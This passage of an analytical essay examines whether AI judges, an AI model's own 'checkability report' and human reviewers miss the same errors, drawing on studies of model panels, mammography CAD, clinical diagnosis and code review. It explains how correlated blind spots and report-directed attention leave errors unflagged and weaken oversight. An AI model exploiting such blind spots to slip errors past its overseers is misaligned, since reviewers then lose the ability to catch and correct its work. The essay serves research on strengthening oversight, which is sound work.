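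*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now old. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with equally correlated errors could not have raised the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

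All nine models were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1 percent, although fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. On the other 22 items that all nine got wrong, their answers were not all the same. The 2026 paper *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* points out that identical wrong answers go unnoticed because there is no disagreement to reveal the error. When reviewers check a step for errors, everyone who misses an error gives the same verdict, that the step is fine, so if they all miss it, no disagreement reveals it.

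The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model and about 94 percent for independent judges with the same individual accuracy. Across four datasets, the best stable method among more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the majority vote and independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.456. The three most correlated pairs all came from different developers.

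When the human annotators were divided on an item, a model that disagreed with the majority may not have made a mistake. But this ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation, because on items where at least 80 percent of annotators agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes.

Correlated judges can also make a panel look more reliable than it is. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) distinguishes a judge's lasting biases from noise that varies between judgments. If twelve judges have independent noise but biases with a correlation of 0.9, averaging their scores reduces the noise to 29 percent of one judge's, but reduces the biases only as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would. The panel's scores are therefore steadier than one judge's but almost as biased.

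The effective number summarises the correlations between pairs of judges, but those correlations don't determine how often all the judges are wrong at once. In the table, 100 errors fall into four groups of 25, and A, B and C are three checkers.

| Group of 25 errors | First arrangement | Second arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C miss | Nobody misses |
| 2 | Only A misses | A and B miss |
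| 3 | Only B misses | A and C miss |
| 4 | Only C misses | B and C miss |

In both arrangements, each checker misses 50 errors and each pair jointly misses 25, so every pairwise correlation is zero. The number of errors missed by all three checkers is 25 in the first arrangement and zero in the second.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and finds that it matters in practice. Sixty-seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, attempted 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that they would all fail on only 2.3 percent. Because 17 is a small number, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. Some of the 17 could also be mistakes in the answer key, which would make every model look wrong. Still,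 a method that chooses among the models' answers must fail when all of them are wrong, so its accuracy on the 330 problems could not exceed 94.8 percent.

### An error that every judge shares

Measuring any of these correlations requires knowing which judgments are wrong. When nobody knows, people often use disagreement between judges as a warning sign. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the judges share.

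Suppose three judges score a proof 8, 8 and 7 out of 10. The proof may deserve an 8, with one judge slightly harsh, or it may deserve a 4, because it depends on a false premise that all three accept and that raises each of their scores by 4 points. The scores are the same in both cases. Subtracting any amount from a proof's true quality and adding it to every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Having scores for thousands of proofs doesn't help, because this is true for each of them.

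The proof also shows that disagreement between judges measures only the individual parts of their errors. Suppose each of nine judges makes an error with a shared part and an individual part. The shared part has a variance of 25, and the individual parts are independent with a variance of 9. Averaging the nine scores reduces the variance from the individual parts to 1 but leaves the shared 25, so the panel's average has a variance of 26. The judges' expected disagreement, measured by the variance of their scores around that average, is 8 with or without the shared part. The panel's average can therefore be accurate or badly wrong, whether the judges agree closely or disagree a good deal.

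Finding the shared part requires either an outside measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor, or further assumptions. One possible assumption is that a claim and its negation can't both be true, so judges who accept both must be wrong about one of them. But judges who share a misconception and apply it consistently will pass this test.

An imperfect anchor can make judges appear to share an error. If an expert used as the anchor rates a proof 2 points too low, every judge's score appears 2 points too high. Afrin and Shihab show that two anchors can correct for this if their mistakes are independent of each other and of the judges' mistakes. One can then calculate the judges' errors relative to each anchor and use the covariance between the two sets, in which the anchors' mistakes cancel on average. Two experts who learned the same false theorem would not make independent mistakes.

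### The checkability report as one more judge

A checkability report adds another judgment about whether each step is sound, and that judgment's errors can correlate with the reviewers' errors. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analysed a similar arrangement in which a computer marks features on a breast X-ray that might indicate cancer, and a human reader examines the X-ray and decides whether to recall the patient. If the two look for features separately, the chance that both overlook the important ones is the product of their miss rates plus a covariance. This covariance is high when the cancers that are hard for the reader are also hard for the computer, which makes the computer's marks less useful.

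Correlated misses can greatly reduce how much a report reassures an overseer. Suppose 10 percent of steps contain an error, the report misses 40 percent of errors and the overseer misses 30 percent, as before, and neither ever flags a correct step. A step that the overseer approves then has a 3.2 percent chance of containing an error. If the report doesn't flag the step either, the chance falls to 1.3 percent when the misses are independent, but only to 2.5 percent when their correlation is 0.5. At the highest correlation these miss rates allow, it stays at 3.2 percent, so the report adds no reassurance.

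Adding the report to a large panel may achieve even less. If its errors were as correlated with those of Kohli's nine judges as the judges' errors were with one another, a tenth vote would make the panel equivalent to 2.21 independent votes, up from 2.18. This calculation counts the report only as a vote, but a flag can also identify a flaw that reviewers can confirm, and one confirmed flaw is enough to reject a proof that nine judges have approved. Correlation reduces the report's value most when the report flags nothing.

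The model and its overseers also differ from separate programming teams in that they have not worked in isolation. *When Does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) extends the earlier mathematical models to teams that share an education, use the same reference books or receive the same corrections. Such contact can make each team's work more reliable, but it can also make one team more likely to fail when the other does. Whether the combined system improves depends on which effect is larger.

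Training a model on its overseers' verdicts could make its report flag more errors but also make the report's misses overlap more with the overseers' misses. Suppose training reduces the share of errors the report doesn't flag from 40 to 30 percent, but raises the correlation between its misses and the overseer's from 0.2 to 0.7. If the overseer still misses 30 percent of errors, the number missed by both rises from about 16 to 24 in every 100.

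A developer who had only the report and the overseer's verdicts would see the additional flags but not the additional errors missing from both. To calculate the correlation, the developer needs a set of errors that someone else has identified, including some that are missing from both.

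## Whether people and models miss the same errors

Several research groups have measured whether people and models miss the same errors by giving both the same material with known answers. Some found that both struggle with the same things, and others found nearly the opposite. The results depend largely on whether the researchers compared kinds of error, categories of task or individual cases.

### People and models reading the same flawed explanations

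In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people and six AI models to find errors in the same explanations. Each explanation came with a picture and a short description of a social situation, and argued step by step that someone's conduct was acceptable or unacceptable. GPT-4V wrote the original explanations, and two annotators checked that they were sound. The researchers left some intact and planted one error in each of the others. For an omission, they deleted a step the verdict depended on and reworded the text to hide the gap. For a contradiction, they rewrote a step so that it denied something stated earlier. For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail found in neither the picture nor the description. Each person read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

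| Planted error | People who reported an error | Detection by the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
| Hallucination | 66% | 50–88% |

People also reported an error in 15.5 percent of the sound explanations, so some of the reports in the table are probably lucky guesses. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their developers have since replaced all three.

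Omissions are probably hard for both people and models to notice because the reader has to think of the missing step, whereas a contradiction is visible in the text. For example, Aletheia's proof of problem 7 in First Proof never justified the finiteness assumption it needed.

In a further test, Park and colleagues ran the same check five times on 50 explanations of each type. It caught the contradictions every time, but it caught omissions in only 28 percent of attempts, and all five attempts together found only 42 percent of the omissions. If every omission had had the same 28 percent chance of detection on each attempt, five attempts would have found 81 percent of them. Repetition helped less than that because some omissions were evidently much harder to detect than others, and the check missed them repeatedly.

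Better instructions made a large difference. The researchers tried three:

| Instruction to the model | False alarms on sound explanations | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a factual or logical error | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Look for these three kinds of error, with definitions | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Also check whether a necessary premise is missing | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

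Suppose 20 of 100 explanations have an omission and the rest are sound. With the second instruction, a model would flag about 16 of the 20, along with 16 sound explanations. With the third, it would flag 18, along with 40 sound ones. The second instruction is clearly the best of the three, and it does not increase false alarms. But someone could write it only because they already knew omissions were a problem. Park and colleagues point out that the errors most in need of detection are those that the person giving the instructions has not anticipated.

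The tone of an explanation also affected what people noticed. The researchers added hedges such as "might" and "perhaps" to some explanations, and confident phrases such as "without doubt" to others. People reported an error in 50 percent of the hedged explanations and 41 percent of the confident ones, although their trust in the model hardly changed. These averages appear to include explanations without errors, so part of the difference may come from fewer false alarms. But the effect was largest for omissions, which people already found hardest to see.

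The experiment shows that people and models have trouble with the same kind of error, but not that they miss the same individual errors. If people miss 61 of 100 omissions and a model misses 50, the overlap could be anywhere from 11 to 50. Only about one person read each explanation, so the data cannot show which omissions most people would miss. The readers were crowd workers judging moral arguments, and some may have thought the deleted step too obvious to need stating. Experts checking a proof might do better.

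### Hard cases for doctors and AI

Medical studies can compare individual cases, because a later test often settles what was wrong with the patient. In the Australian breast screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram separately. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) studied 729 cancers in women whose previous mammogram both radiologists had reported as normal. Experts who knew the diagnoses reviewed the earlier images and judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible and that the radiologists should have acted on them.

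The better of two AI systems detected 83.0 percent of the cancers that both radiologists had missed and 89.5 percent of the others. The second detected 79.8 and 87.3 percent. Each system was therefore about 1.6 times as likely to miss a cancer if both radiologists had missed it, though each still found roughly four in five of those cancers.

It is less clear how many of the cancers the AI would have caught at the time, because both systems were probably given later images, on which the cancers would have been easier to see. That would explain why they also detected nearly nine in ten of the cancers that the experts could not see on the earlier images even in hindsight.

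A much smaller comparison found complete overlap. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compares the diagnoses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two groups of physicians made separately on 40 cases. A group counted as right on a case if more than half of its diagnoses were correct. Claude was right on 36 cases and the senior physicians on 23, but both groups of physicians were wrong on all four cases that Claude missed. If Claude's four misses had fallen at random, the chance that all of them would be among the senior physicians' 17 would have been less than 3 percent. Review by either group would therefore have been of little use in correcting Claude's diagnoses. Four misses are too few to support a general estimate.

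### Similar mistakes, and judges that agree against people

People and models can also arrive at the same wrong answer. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) examines 3,202 multiple-choice questions and reports that when models answer wrongly, they tend to choose the wrong option that students choose most often. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied puzzles that require inferring a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They searched for short computer programs that would reproduce each wrong answer, and found one for about half of people's wrong answers and about half of models'. In both groups, the wrong rules tended to be too simple, to fit only some of the examples, or to depend on the wrong features. A reviewer who also favours simple rules might well accept such an answer, although the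 study does not show that people and models failed the same puzzles.

In two studies that measured errors against human labels, AI judges often made the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted grade and writes no text. In the 84 cases where Jev was most confident of a grade that differed from the human one, the language models gave the same grade as Jev in 96 percent of their verdicts. Independent errors would have produced 50 percent agreement. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) reports that two AI judges shared about two-thirds of their errors.

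The human grades may have been wrong, rather than the judges. Seventy-two of Jev's confident errors came from collections with several human raters per item, and the raters had disagreed on 62 of those. In a collection of essays by language learners, nearly half of the average human grades fell exactly halfway between two levels, so the "correct" grade depended on how the researchers rounded. A second classifier graded these essays almost half a level too low if the researchers rounded up, and almost exactly right on average if they rounded down. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. Disagreement cannot explain the ten errors on which the raters were unanimous, but those are few.

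Whichever side was wrong, models agree with one another and differ from people in these cases. The cases are evidence that a second model is a poor check on the first. They are weak evidence on whether a person would be a better one, because an answer that the raters and the models all misjudged in the same way would count as correct. *CulturalRiddles* contains one sign of overlap between models and people. Human raters disagreed on 27 percent of the answers that divided the AI judges, but on only about 3 percent of those on which the judges agreed.

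### Evidence that people and models err differently

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on short puzzles that most people can solve. Across 19 categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so categories that were harder for people tended to be easier for models. Models almost always solved the logical deduction puzzles, on which people did worst, but did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy.

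How the researchers chose the puzzles may explain some of this. They kept a puzzle only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. In a category where models are strong, a puzzle that one of them fails is probably trickier than usual, so more people will fail it too. Also, the human scores cover all 315 candidate puzzles, while the models' scores cover only the 136 that passed later checks.

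A correlation across categories also doesn't show whether people and models fail the same problems within a category. People could do better at arithmetic than at counting, and models the reverse, while both still failed the same arithmetic problems. On the final puzzles, models scored 89 percent where all four human testers had succeeded and 93 percent where one had failed, so the puzzles that one person failed were no harder for models. This comparison covers only a narrow range of difficulty, because Kelly and colleagues had discarded every puzzle that fewer than three people solved.

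*HUME* (2025) reports the opposite for language tasks, with a correlation of 0.52 between human and model scores across 19 task-language combinations. The two results are compatible because 73 percent of the models' wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* came from misreading pictures. The positive correlation may be the better guide for someone reviewing a written argument.

Comparisons on individual items are more informative, and they suggest a modest overlap. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four models judged whether images of the kind used as legal evidence were synthetic. On 999 images, successes and failures correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models, and at 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. If two checkers each miss 30 of 100 errors, the joint-miss formula gives 9 shared misses when they are independent, about 15 at a correlation of 0.3 and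 about 25 at 0.75. By this measure, a person is a much better second checker than another model, but still shares more misses with the first model than an independent checker would.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), the largest medical comparison, found a similar result. It used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 sets of diagnoses from physicians. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each gave the five most likely diagnoses for each case. When a model's list omitted the correct diagnosis, an individual physician gave it 30 to 38 percent of the time, and groups of five physicians gave it 55 to 65 percent. Adding one physician's diagnoses to a model's improved the accuracy of every model, even though most models were more accurate than the average physician.

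Zöller and colleagues conclude that people and models make different kinds of errors. When both members of a pair were wrong, a physician and a model were less likely than two models to rank the same wrong diagnosis first. This difference helps an overseer, who can tell from two conflicting answers that at least one is wrong.

Their figures also show that the misses overlapped. Physicians gave the correct diagnosis in 51 percent of all cases, but in at most 38 percent of those that a model had missed. The most accurate model missed 34 percent of cases and physicians missed 49 percent, so if their misses were independent, both would have missed about 17 percent. The published percentages imply that both missed about 24 percent, a correlation of about 0.3. This is close to the figure for the legal images, although the tasks had little in common. The models in the medical study are now very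 old, and newer models' misses could overlap more or less with those of physicians.

Kelly and colleagues' results only partly support the claim by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, on the blog Schneier on Security, that AI mistakes are unlike human ones and do not cluster around particular topics. The models failed at things that people find trivial, and a model that failed one puzzle was only slightly more likely to fail a near copy of it, so such errors would look random to a person reading one model's answers. But the errors clustered in visual tasks, and different models tended to fail the same puzzles. In one group of four nearly identical spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version.

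Schneier and Sanders themselves listed some exceptions. Like people answering a survey, models can change their answers when a question's wording changes slightly. They tend to favour familiar answers, and some handle the middle of a long document poorly. A reviewer who reads the middle of a long proof less carefully may therefore rely on the model most where it is also least reliable.

### A paired-error audit

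Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that a hospital measure this overlap on its own cases before it adopts a model. A clinician first records a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's output. A fixed version of the model then receives the same information, and evaluators score both answers against a reference standard chosen in advance. Each case goes into one of four cells, according to whether the clinician, the model, both or neither made an error. The table shows the results of an invented audit of 1,000 cases, with brackets giving the rates expected if the two sets of errors were independent.

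| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 84.5% (83.7%) | 6.0% (6.8%) |
| **Clinician wrong** | 8.0% (8.8%) | 1.5% (0.71%) |

The clinician alone is wrong in 8.0 percent of cases, the model alone in 6.0 percent, and both in 1.5 percent, so their total error rates are 9.5 and 7.5 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075, or 0.71 percent, of cases. The observed 1.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.9 to 2.5 percent) is 2.1 times that rate. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a hospital reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the expected rate, which here is 0.86 percent. This model would fail because the whole interval lies above that limit.

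That rule may be too strict. The correlation in this example is only about 0.10, and the ratio looks large mainly because both kinds of error are rare. The clinician gets 9.5 percent of cases wrong, and the model gets 84 percent of those right (8.0 percent of all cases), compared with 92.5 percent if the errors were independent. A hospital that rejected the model because of the overlap could lose a useful second opinion. Amoei and colleagues do ask for a separate, tighter limit on cases that could cause serious harm, where a few shared errors matter more.

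Shared errors are also rare, so the audit needs many cases. If the whole confidence interval has to lie below the limit, a clinician and model with fully independent errors would pass only 3 percent of audits with 1,000 cases and 60 percent of audits with 20,000. Every case needs a reference diagnosis, which makes an audit of that size expensive. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published all four cells for unaided clinicians and a fixed model on its own cases.

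A developer could audit checkability reports in much the same way. Reviewers would examine work containing known errors without seeing the model's report, because reading it first would mean their check was no longer independent. The developer would then record which errors the reviewers caught, which the report flagged, and which both missed.

### Do people share a training too?

One objection to relying on human reviewers is that they read the same textbooks and learn the same habits. The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately but still made some of the same mistakes. If a common background causes correlated errors, a human reviewer might seem no better than a second model.

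Ghanem (2026) replies to this objection in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software that AI models write, defend and test. He accepts that people may well make the same mistakes as one another, but argues that what matters here is whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the model. A person and a model learn by different processes, from different data and with different aims, so he expects their errors to be less correlated than those of two models. As evidence, he cites images altered slightly to fool a classifier. These often fool other classifiers too, but they affect people only when people see them very briefly, and even then much less.

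The correlations from the legal images support him, since people resembled the models far less than the models resembled one another. AI training also seems to make models more alike than a common education makes people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. It cites older research in which the usual figure for human forecasters was between 0.1 and 0.3, though on different questions.

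The altered images are weaker evidence about language models. They are designed to exploit how a classifier processes pixels, whereas a language model's errors in a proof or a diagnosis often come from what it has read. Much of that is human writing, and developers then train the model on human judgments. Amoei and colleagues note that a model trained on medical text may absorb the same rules of thumb that mislead clinicians. A language model and its reviewers have therefore learned from data that is only partly different.

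A low average correlation can also hide a group of errors that nobody catches. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 errors come from a misconception that the model and the reviewer share, so both miss all 50, and that each independently misses a quarter of the other 950. The correlation over all 1,000 errors is then 0.13, less than half the correlation of about 0.3 for the legal images and the medical cases. An auditor who saw the 0.13 might reasonably call the reviewer nearly independent, but no amount of review would expose the 50 shared errors.

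Ghanem proposes measuring each reviewer's independence from each model instead of assuming it. His measure divides the reviewer's miss rate on the model's own errors by their miss rate on errors someone else planted. A reviewer who misses 45 percent of the model's errors and 30 percent of the planted ones has a ratio of 1.5, where 1 would indicate independence. Calculating the ratio separately for each kind of error could reveal a problem that the average conceals, but only for kinds of error that someone has recognised.

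### When the reference answer is wrong

All these comparisons depend on a reference that the researchers treated as correct. Jiang and colleagues had laboratory confirmation of every cancer, which is about as good as a reference can be, but they still relied on experts to decide which cancers the radiologists should have seen. Zöller and colleagues used diagnoses that the case writers supplied and an editorial board approved. Kelly and colleagues removed 115 of 251 groups of puzzles after an audit found problems including ambiguous wording and wrong reference answers.

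Park and colleagues avoided part of the problem by planting the errors themselves, but researchers can plant only errors that they recognise as errors. Gorbett and colleagues estimated a minimum number of errors that two models share, without using reference answers, by counting the cases in which both models accept a claim and also its opposite. This count leaves out false beliefs that the models hold consistently.

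A wrong reference can make the overlap look larger or smaller than it is. In the audit of 1,000 cases, suppose the reference was wrong in 5 of the 15 cases recorded as shared errors, and the clinician and the model were right. The true rate of shared errors would then be 1.0 percent, or 1.6 times the expected rate instead of 2.1. The hospital could discover this by asking another expert to review those 15 cases.

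Suppose instead that the clinician, the model and the reference were all wrong in the same way in 10 of the 845 cases recorded as shared successes. The true rate of shared errors would then be 2.5 percent, 2.8 times the expected rate. To find those ten cases, the hospital would have to recheck all 845 with an expert who did not make the same mistake.

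## How a model's report changes what reviewers notice

In a paired audit, reviewers don't see the model's report. In ordinary use, they read the report first to decide where to look, and this changes which errors they find.

### Less time for the unflagged parts

A reviewer with two hours for a long proof cannot read every step closely. If the model's report marks some steps as hard to check, the reviewer will probably spend more time on those and less on the others. But the errors that the model doesn't know about are mostly in the unmarked steps, where the reviewer has no warning of them.

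Suppose reviewers miss 30 of 100 errors when they have no report from the model. With a report that flags 60 of the 100, they review the flagged parts closely and miss 10 percent of those errors, or 6. They review the rest less closely and miss 60 percent of the other 40, or 24, so they still miss 30 in total.

This example assumes that, before the report, reviewers found the unflagged errors no harder to catch than the flagged ones. If the model's misses and the reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example, reviewers were already missing 23 of the 40 unflagged errors. If they then check those errors less closely, they might miss 80 percent of them, or 32, which would raise the total missed to 38.

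| Errors missed | Among the 60 the model flags | Among the 40 it does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses, no report | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Independent misses, with report | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Correlated misses, no report | 7 | 23 | 30 |
| Correlated misses, with report | 6 | 32 | 38 |

The joint misses, in the third column, increase in both cases, even where the total stays the same. Reviewers are unlikely to notice the increase. In the first case, they catch 54 flagged errors instead of 42, while the 12 additional errors they miss elsewhere are not recorded.

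As before, let *a* be the share of errors that the report leaves unflagged. Let *b*_f and *b*_u be the reviewers' miss rates on flagged and unflagged errors when they work without the report, and *w*_f and *w*_u their miss rates on the same errors when they work with it. The report reduces the number of missed errors only if

(1 − *a*)(*b*_f − *w*_f) > *a*(*w*_u − *b*_u).

The left side is the gain on flagged errors and the right side is the loss on unflagged ones. With independent misses, both sides equal 0.12, so the report doesn't change the total number of errors reviewers catch. With correlated misses, reviewers catch 1 more flagged error in every 100 errors but miss 9 more unflagged ones. Even a perfect reading of the flagged parts could catch only 7 more errors, because reviewers would have caught the other 53 flagged errors without the report.

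### Cancers that the computer left unmarked

Breast screening provided an early test of this. A computer-aided detection (CAD) program called R2 ImageChecker marked areas of a mammogram that might show cancer, so that a human reader would examine them. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 British film readers 60 cases with the program's marks. Thirty of the cases were cancers, and the researchers had deliberately chosen many on which the program failed. The readers did so badly that the researchers asked 19 others to judge the same cases without the marks. The table shows how often readers recalled a patient with cancer for further tests.

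| What the program did | Cancers | Readers with marks | Readers without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

All readers found the unmarked cancers hard to detect, but those who had the program's output did much worse. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six, readers detected 33 percent of the unmarked cancers with the program and 54 percent without it.

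Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may have searched a mammogram less thoroughly when it had no marks, or they may have noticed something doubtful and taken the lack of a mark as a sign that it was harmless. More time would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

Some readers did not realise how often the program was failing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five found its marks more useful than in an earlier trial because fewer seemed distracting.

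The comparison was not randomised, and the two groups consisted of different people. The program also failed on two-thirds of the cancers, compared with about 30 percent in the earlier trial, which had found no significant effect on readers' average performance. The loss would be smaller at the lower failure rate, which is more usual. Suppose a program marks 70 of 100 cancers correctly, marks the wrong area in 20 and leaves 10 unmarked. If readers' performance fell as much as in the table, they would miss about 5 more of the 30 cancers that the program failed to mark correctly. The marks would have to help them find at least 5 more of the other 70 to make up for this.

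### Flags on code and written answers

Software reviewers also tend to focus on the code a model comments on. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small programs with planted faults. When developers started from a review by ChatGPT, they concentrated on the places it mentioned and kept 89 percent of the issues it raised. They commented on a much wider variety of places when they worked alone. ChatGPT's review helped them find more minor faults but no more serious ones, and it saved no time. Even a review that listed every planted fault saved none, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

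Extra time on a flagged part may not make the review more thorough. In an eye-tracking study, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), developers looked longer at code labelled as written by a language model, but their eye movements did not indicate a more thorough review. People had written all the code, so the label alone caused the difference. If flags have the same effect, the miss rate on flagged errors may not fall from 30 to 10 percent the way it did in the first example.

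Marks that show a model's uncertainty are closer to a checkability report. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking the uncertainty of individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often, but there was no evidence that they got better at detecting its errors. Marking the uncertainty of relations did not increase agreement, but people opened fewer links and ran fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

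*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. *HoT* (2025) reports that highlighting the supporting facts in an answer also sped up checking and made people more likely to accept the answer. Faster review is useful, but higher confidence without higher accuracy could lead a reviewer to stop too early.

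### Deferring on what one does not know

Reviewers may also adopt a model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on using AI, including how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent did.

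For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. This group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Both groups had access to advice, so the trial does not show whether the physicians would have done better without it.

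Experience gives reviewers some protection against an AI's wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. A wrong suggestion probably influences reviewers more than a missing flag does, so these figures don't measure the harm from an incomplete report.

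A reviewer who lacks the knowledge to check a model's answer may defer to it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than either did alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6), and accuracy was highest when people sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered on their own when they knew the answer and deferred to the model otherwise, which would make the 2022 result weaker evidence than it seemed that people can oversee a model by questioning it. The message counts don't prove this, because harder questions could also have led to longer conversations.

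Such a strategy works only while people can answer some of the questions that the model gets wrong, since those are the only errors they catch. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right, and a person knows the answers to 10 of the 25 it gets wrong. Together they get 85 right. A better model gets 95 right, and the person knows the answer to only one of the other five, so together they get 96. Their joint score rises, but the share of the model's errors that the person corrects falls from 40 to 20 percent. Once the model correctly answers every question the person can answer, that share is zero.

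Recchia and colleagues then tested whether research could make up for missing knowledge. They gave 106 people 48 questions on law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban, each with two possible answers. Participants first stated how likely each answer was. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received something like a checkability report, a list of questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

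The list did not improve people's accuracy. Those who had it were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those without it and 75 percent for GPT-4 alone. Experts judged only 39 percent of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

On questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, people became more confident in its answer after their research. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it, which is weak evidence from someone who can't recognise a contradiction. The research still helped somewhat, since people moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. The participants were not experts and GPT-4 is now old, but a specialist reviewing work outside their own field could be in a similar position.

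### When directing attention pays

The argument for a report is strongest when reviewers have too little time to read most of the work. Suppose 20 of 1,000 steps are wrong, and a reviewer has time to read only 100 closely and misses 10 percent of the errors in them. A random 100 steps would contain 2 errors on average. If a report flags 100 steps that contain 12 errors, the reviewer who reads those will find about 11. Following the report takes little attention away from the other 900 steps, because the reviewer would have left most of them unread anyway.

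Some mammography studies found clear gains of this sort. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that had originally been judged normal, 31 of them from women whose cancer appeared before their next screening. The CAD program marked the site of the cancer in 16 of the 31. The radiologists identified cancer in 32.2 percent of their readings of these 31 cases without the program and in 42.1 percent with it. The share of healthy cases they recalled also rose, from 16.9 to 23.9 percent, or about two additional false alarms for each additional cancer found.

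These gains are compatible with Alberdi and colleagues' results. In *The message matters* (2024), Patterson and Kunar summarise earlier research as showing that such systems help when they are accurate and lead to more misses when they fail.

### Judging before reading the report

One remedy is for reviewers to finish an ordinary review before they see the report, then use it only for a second look. In the first example, the second look would reduce missed errors in the flagged parts from 18 to 6 and leave the 12 elsewhere unchanged, so the total would fall from 30 to 18. When the misses are correlated, the total falls only from 30 to 29, but it does not rise to 38.

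According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to interpret digital mammograms before they see the computer's marks, and forbids them to disregard a finding because the computer didn't mark it. The second requirement matters because a reviewer who looks first can still drop a correct suspicion after seeing the computer's output. Readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study were told to look at the films before the program's output, and participants in Recchia and colleagues' study stated their own view first, but neither precaution was enough. A stricter procedure would record the reviewer's objections and require evidence from outside the report before anyone withdrew them.

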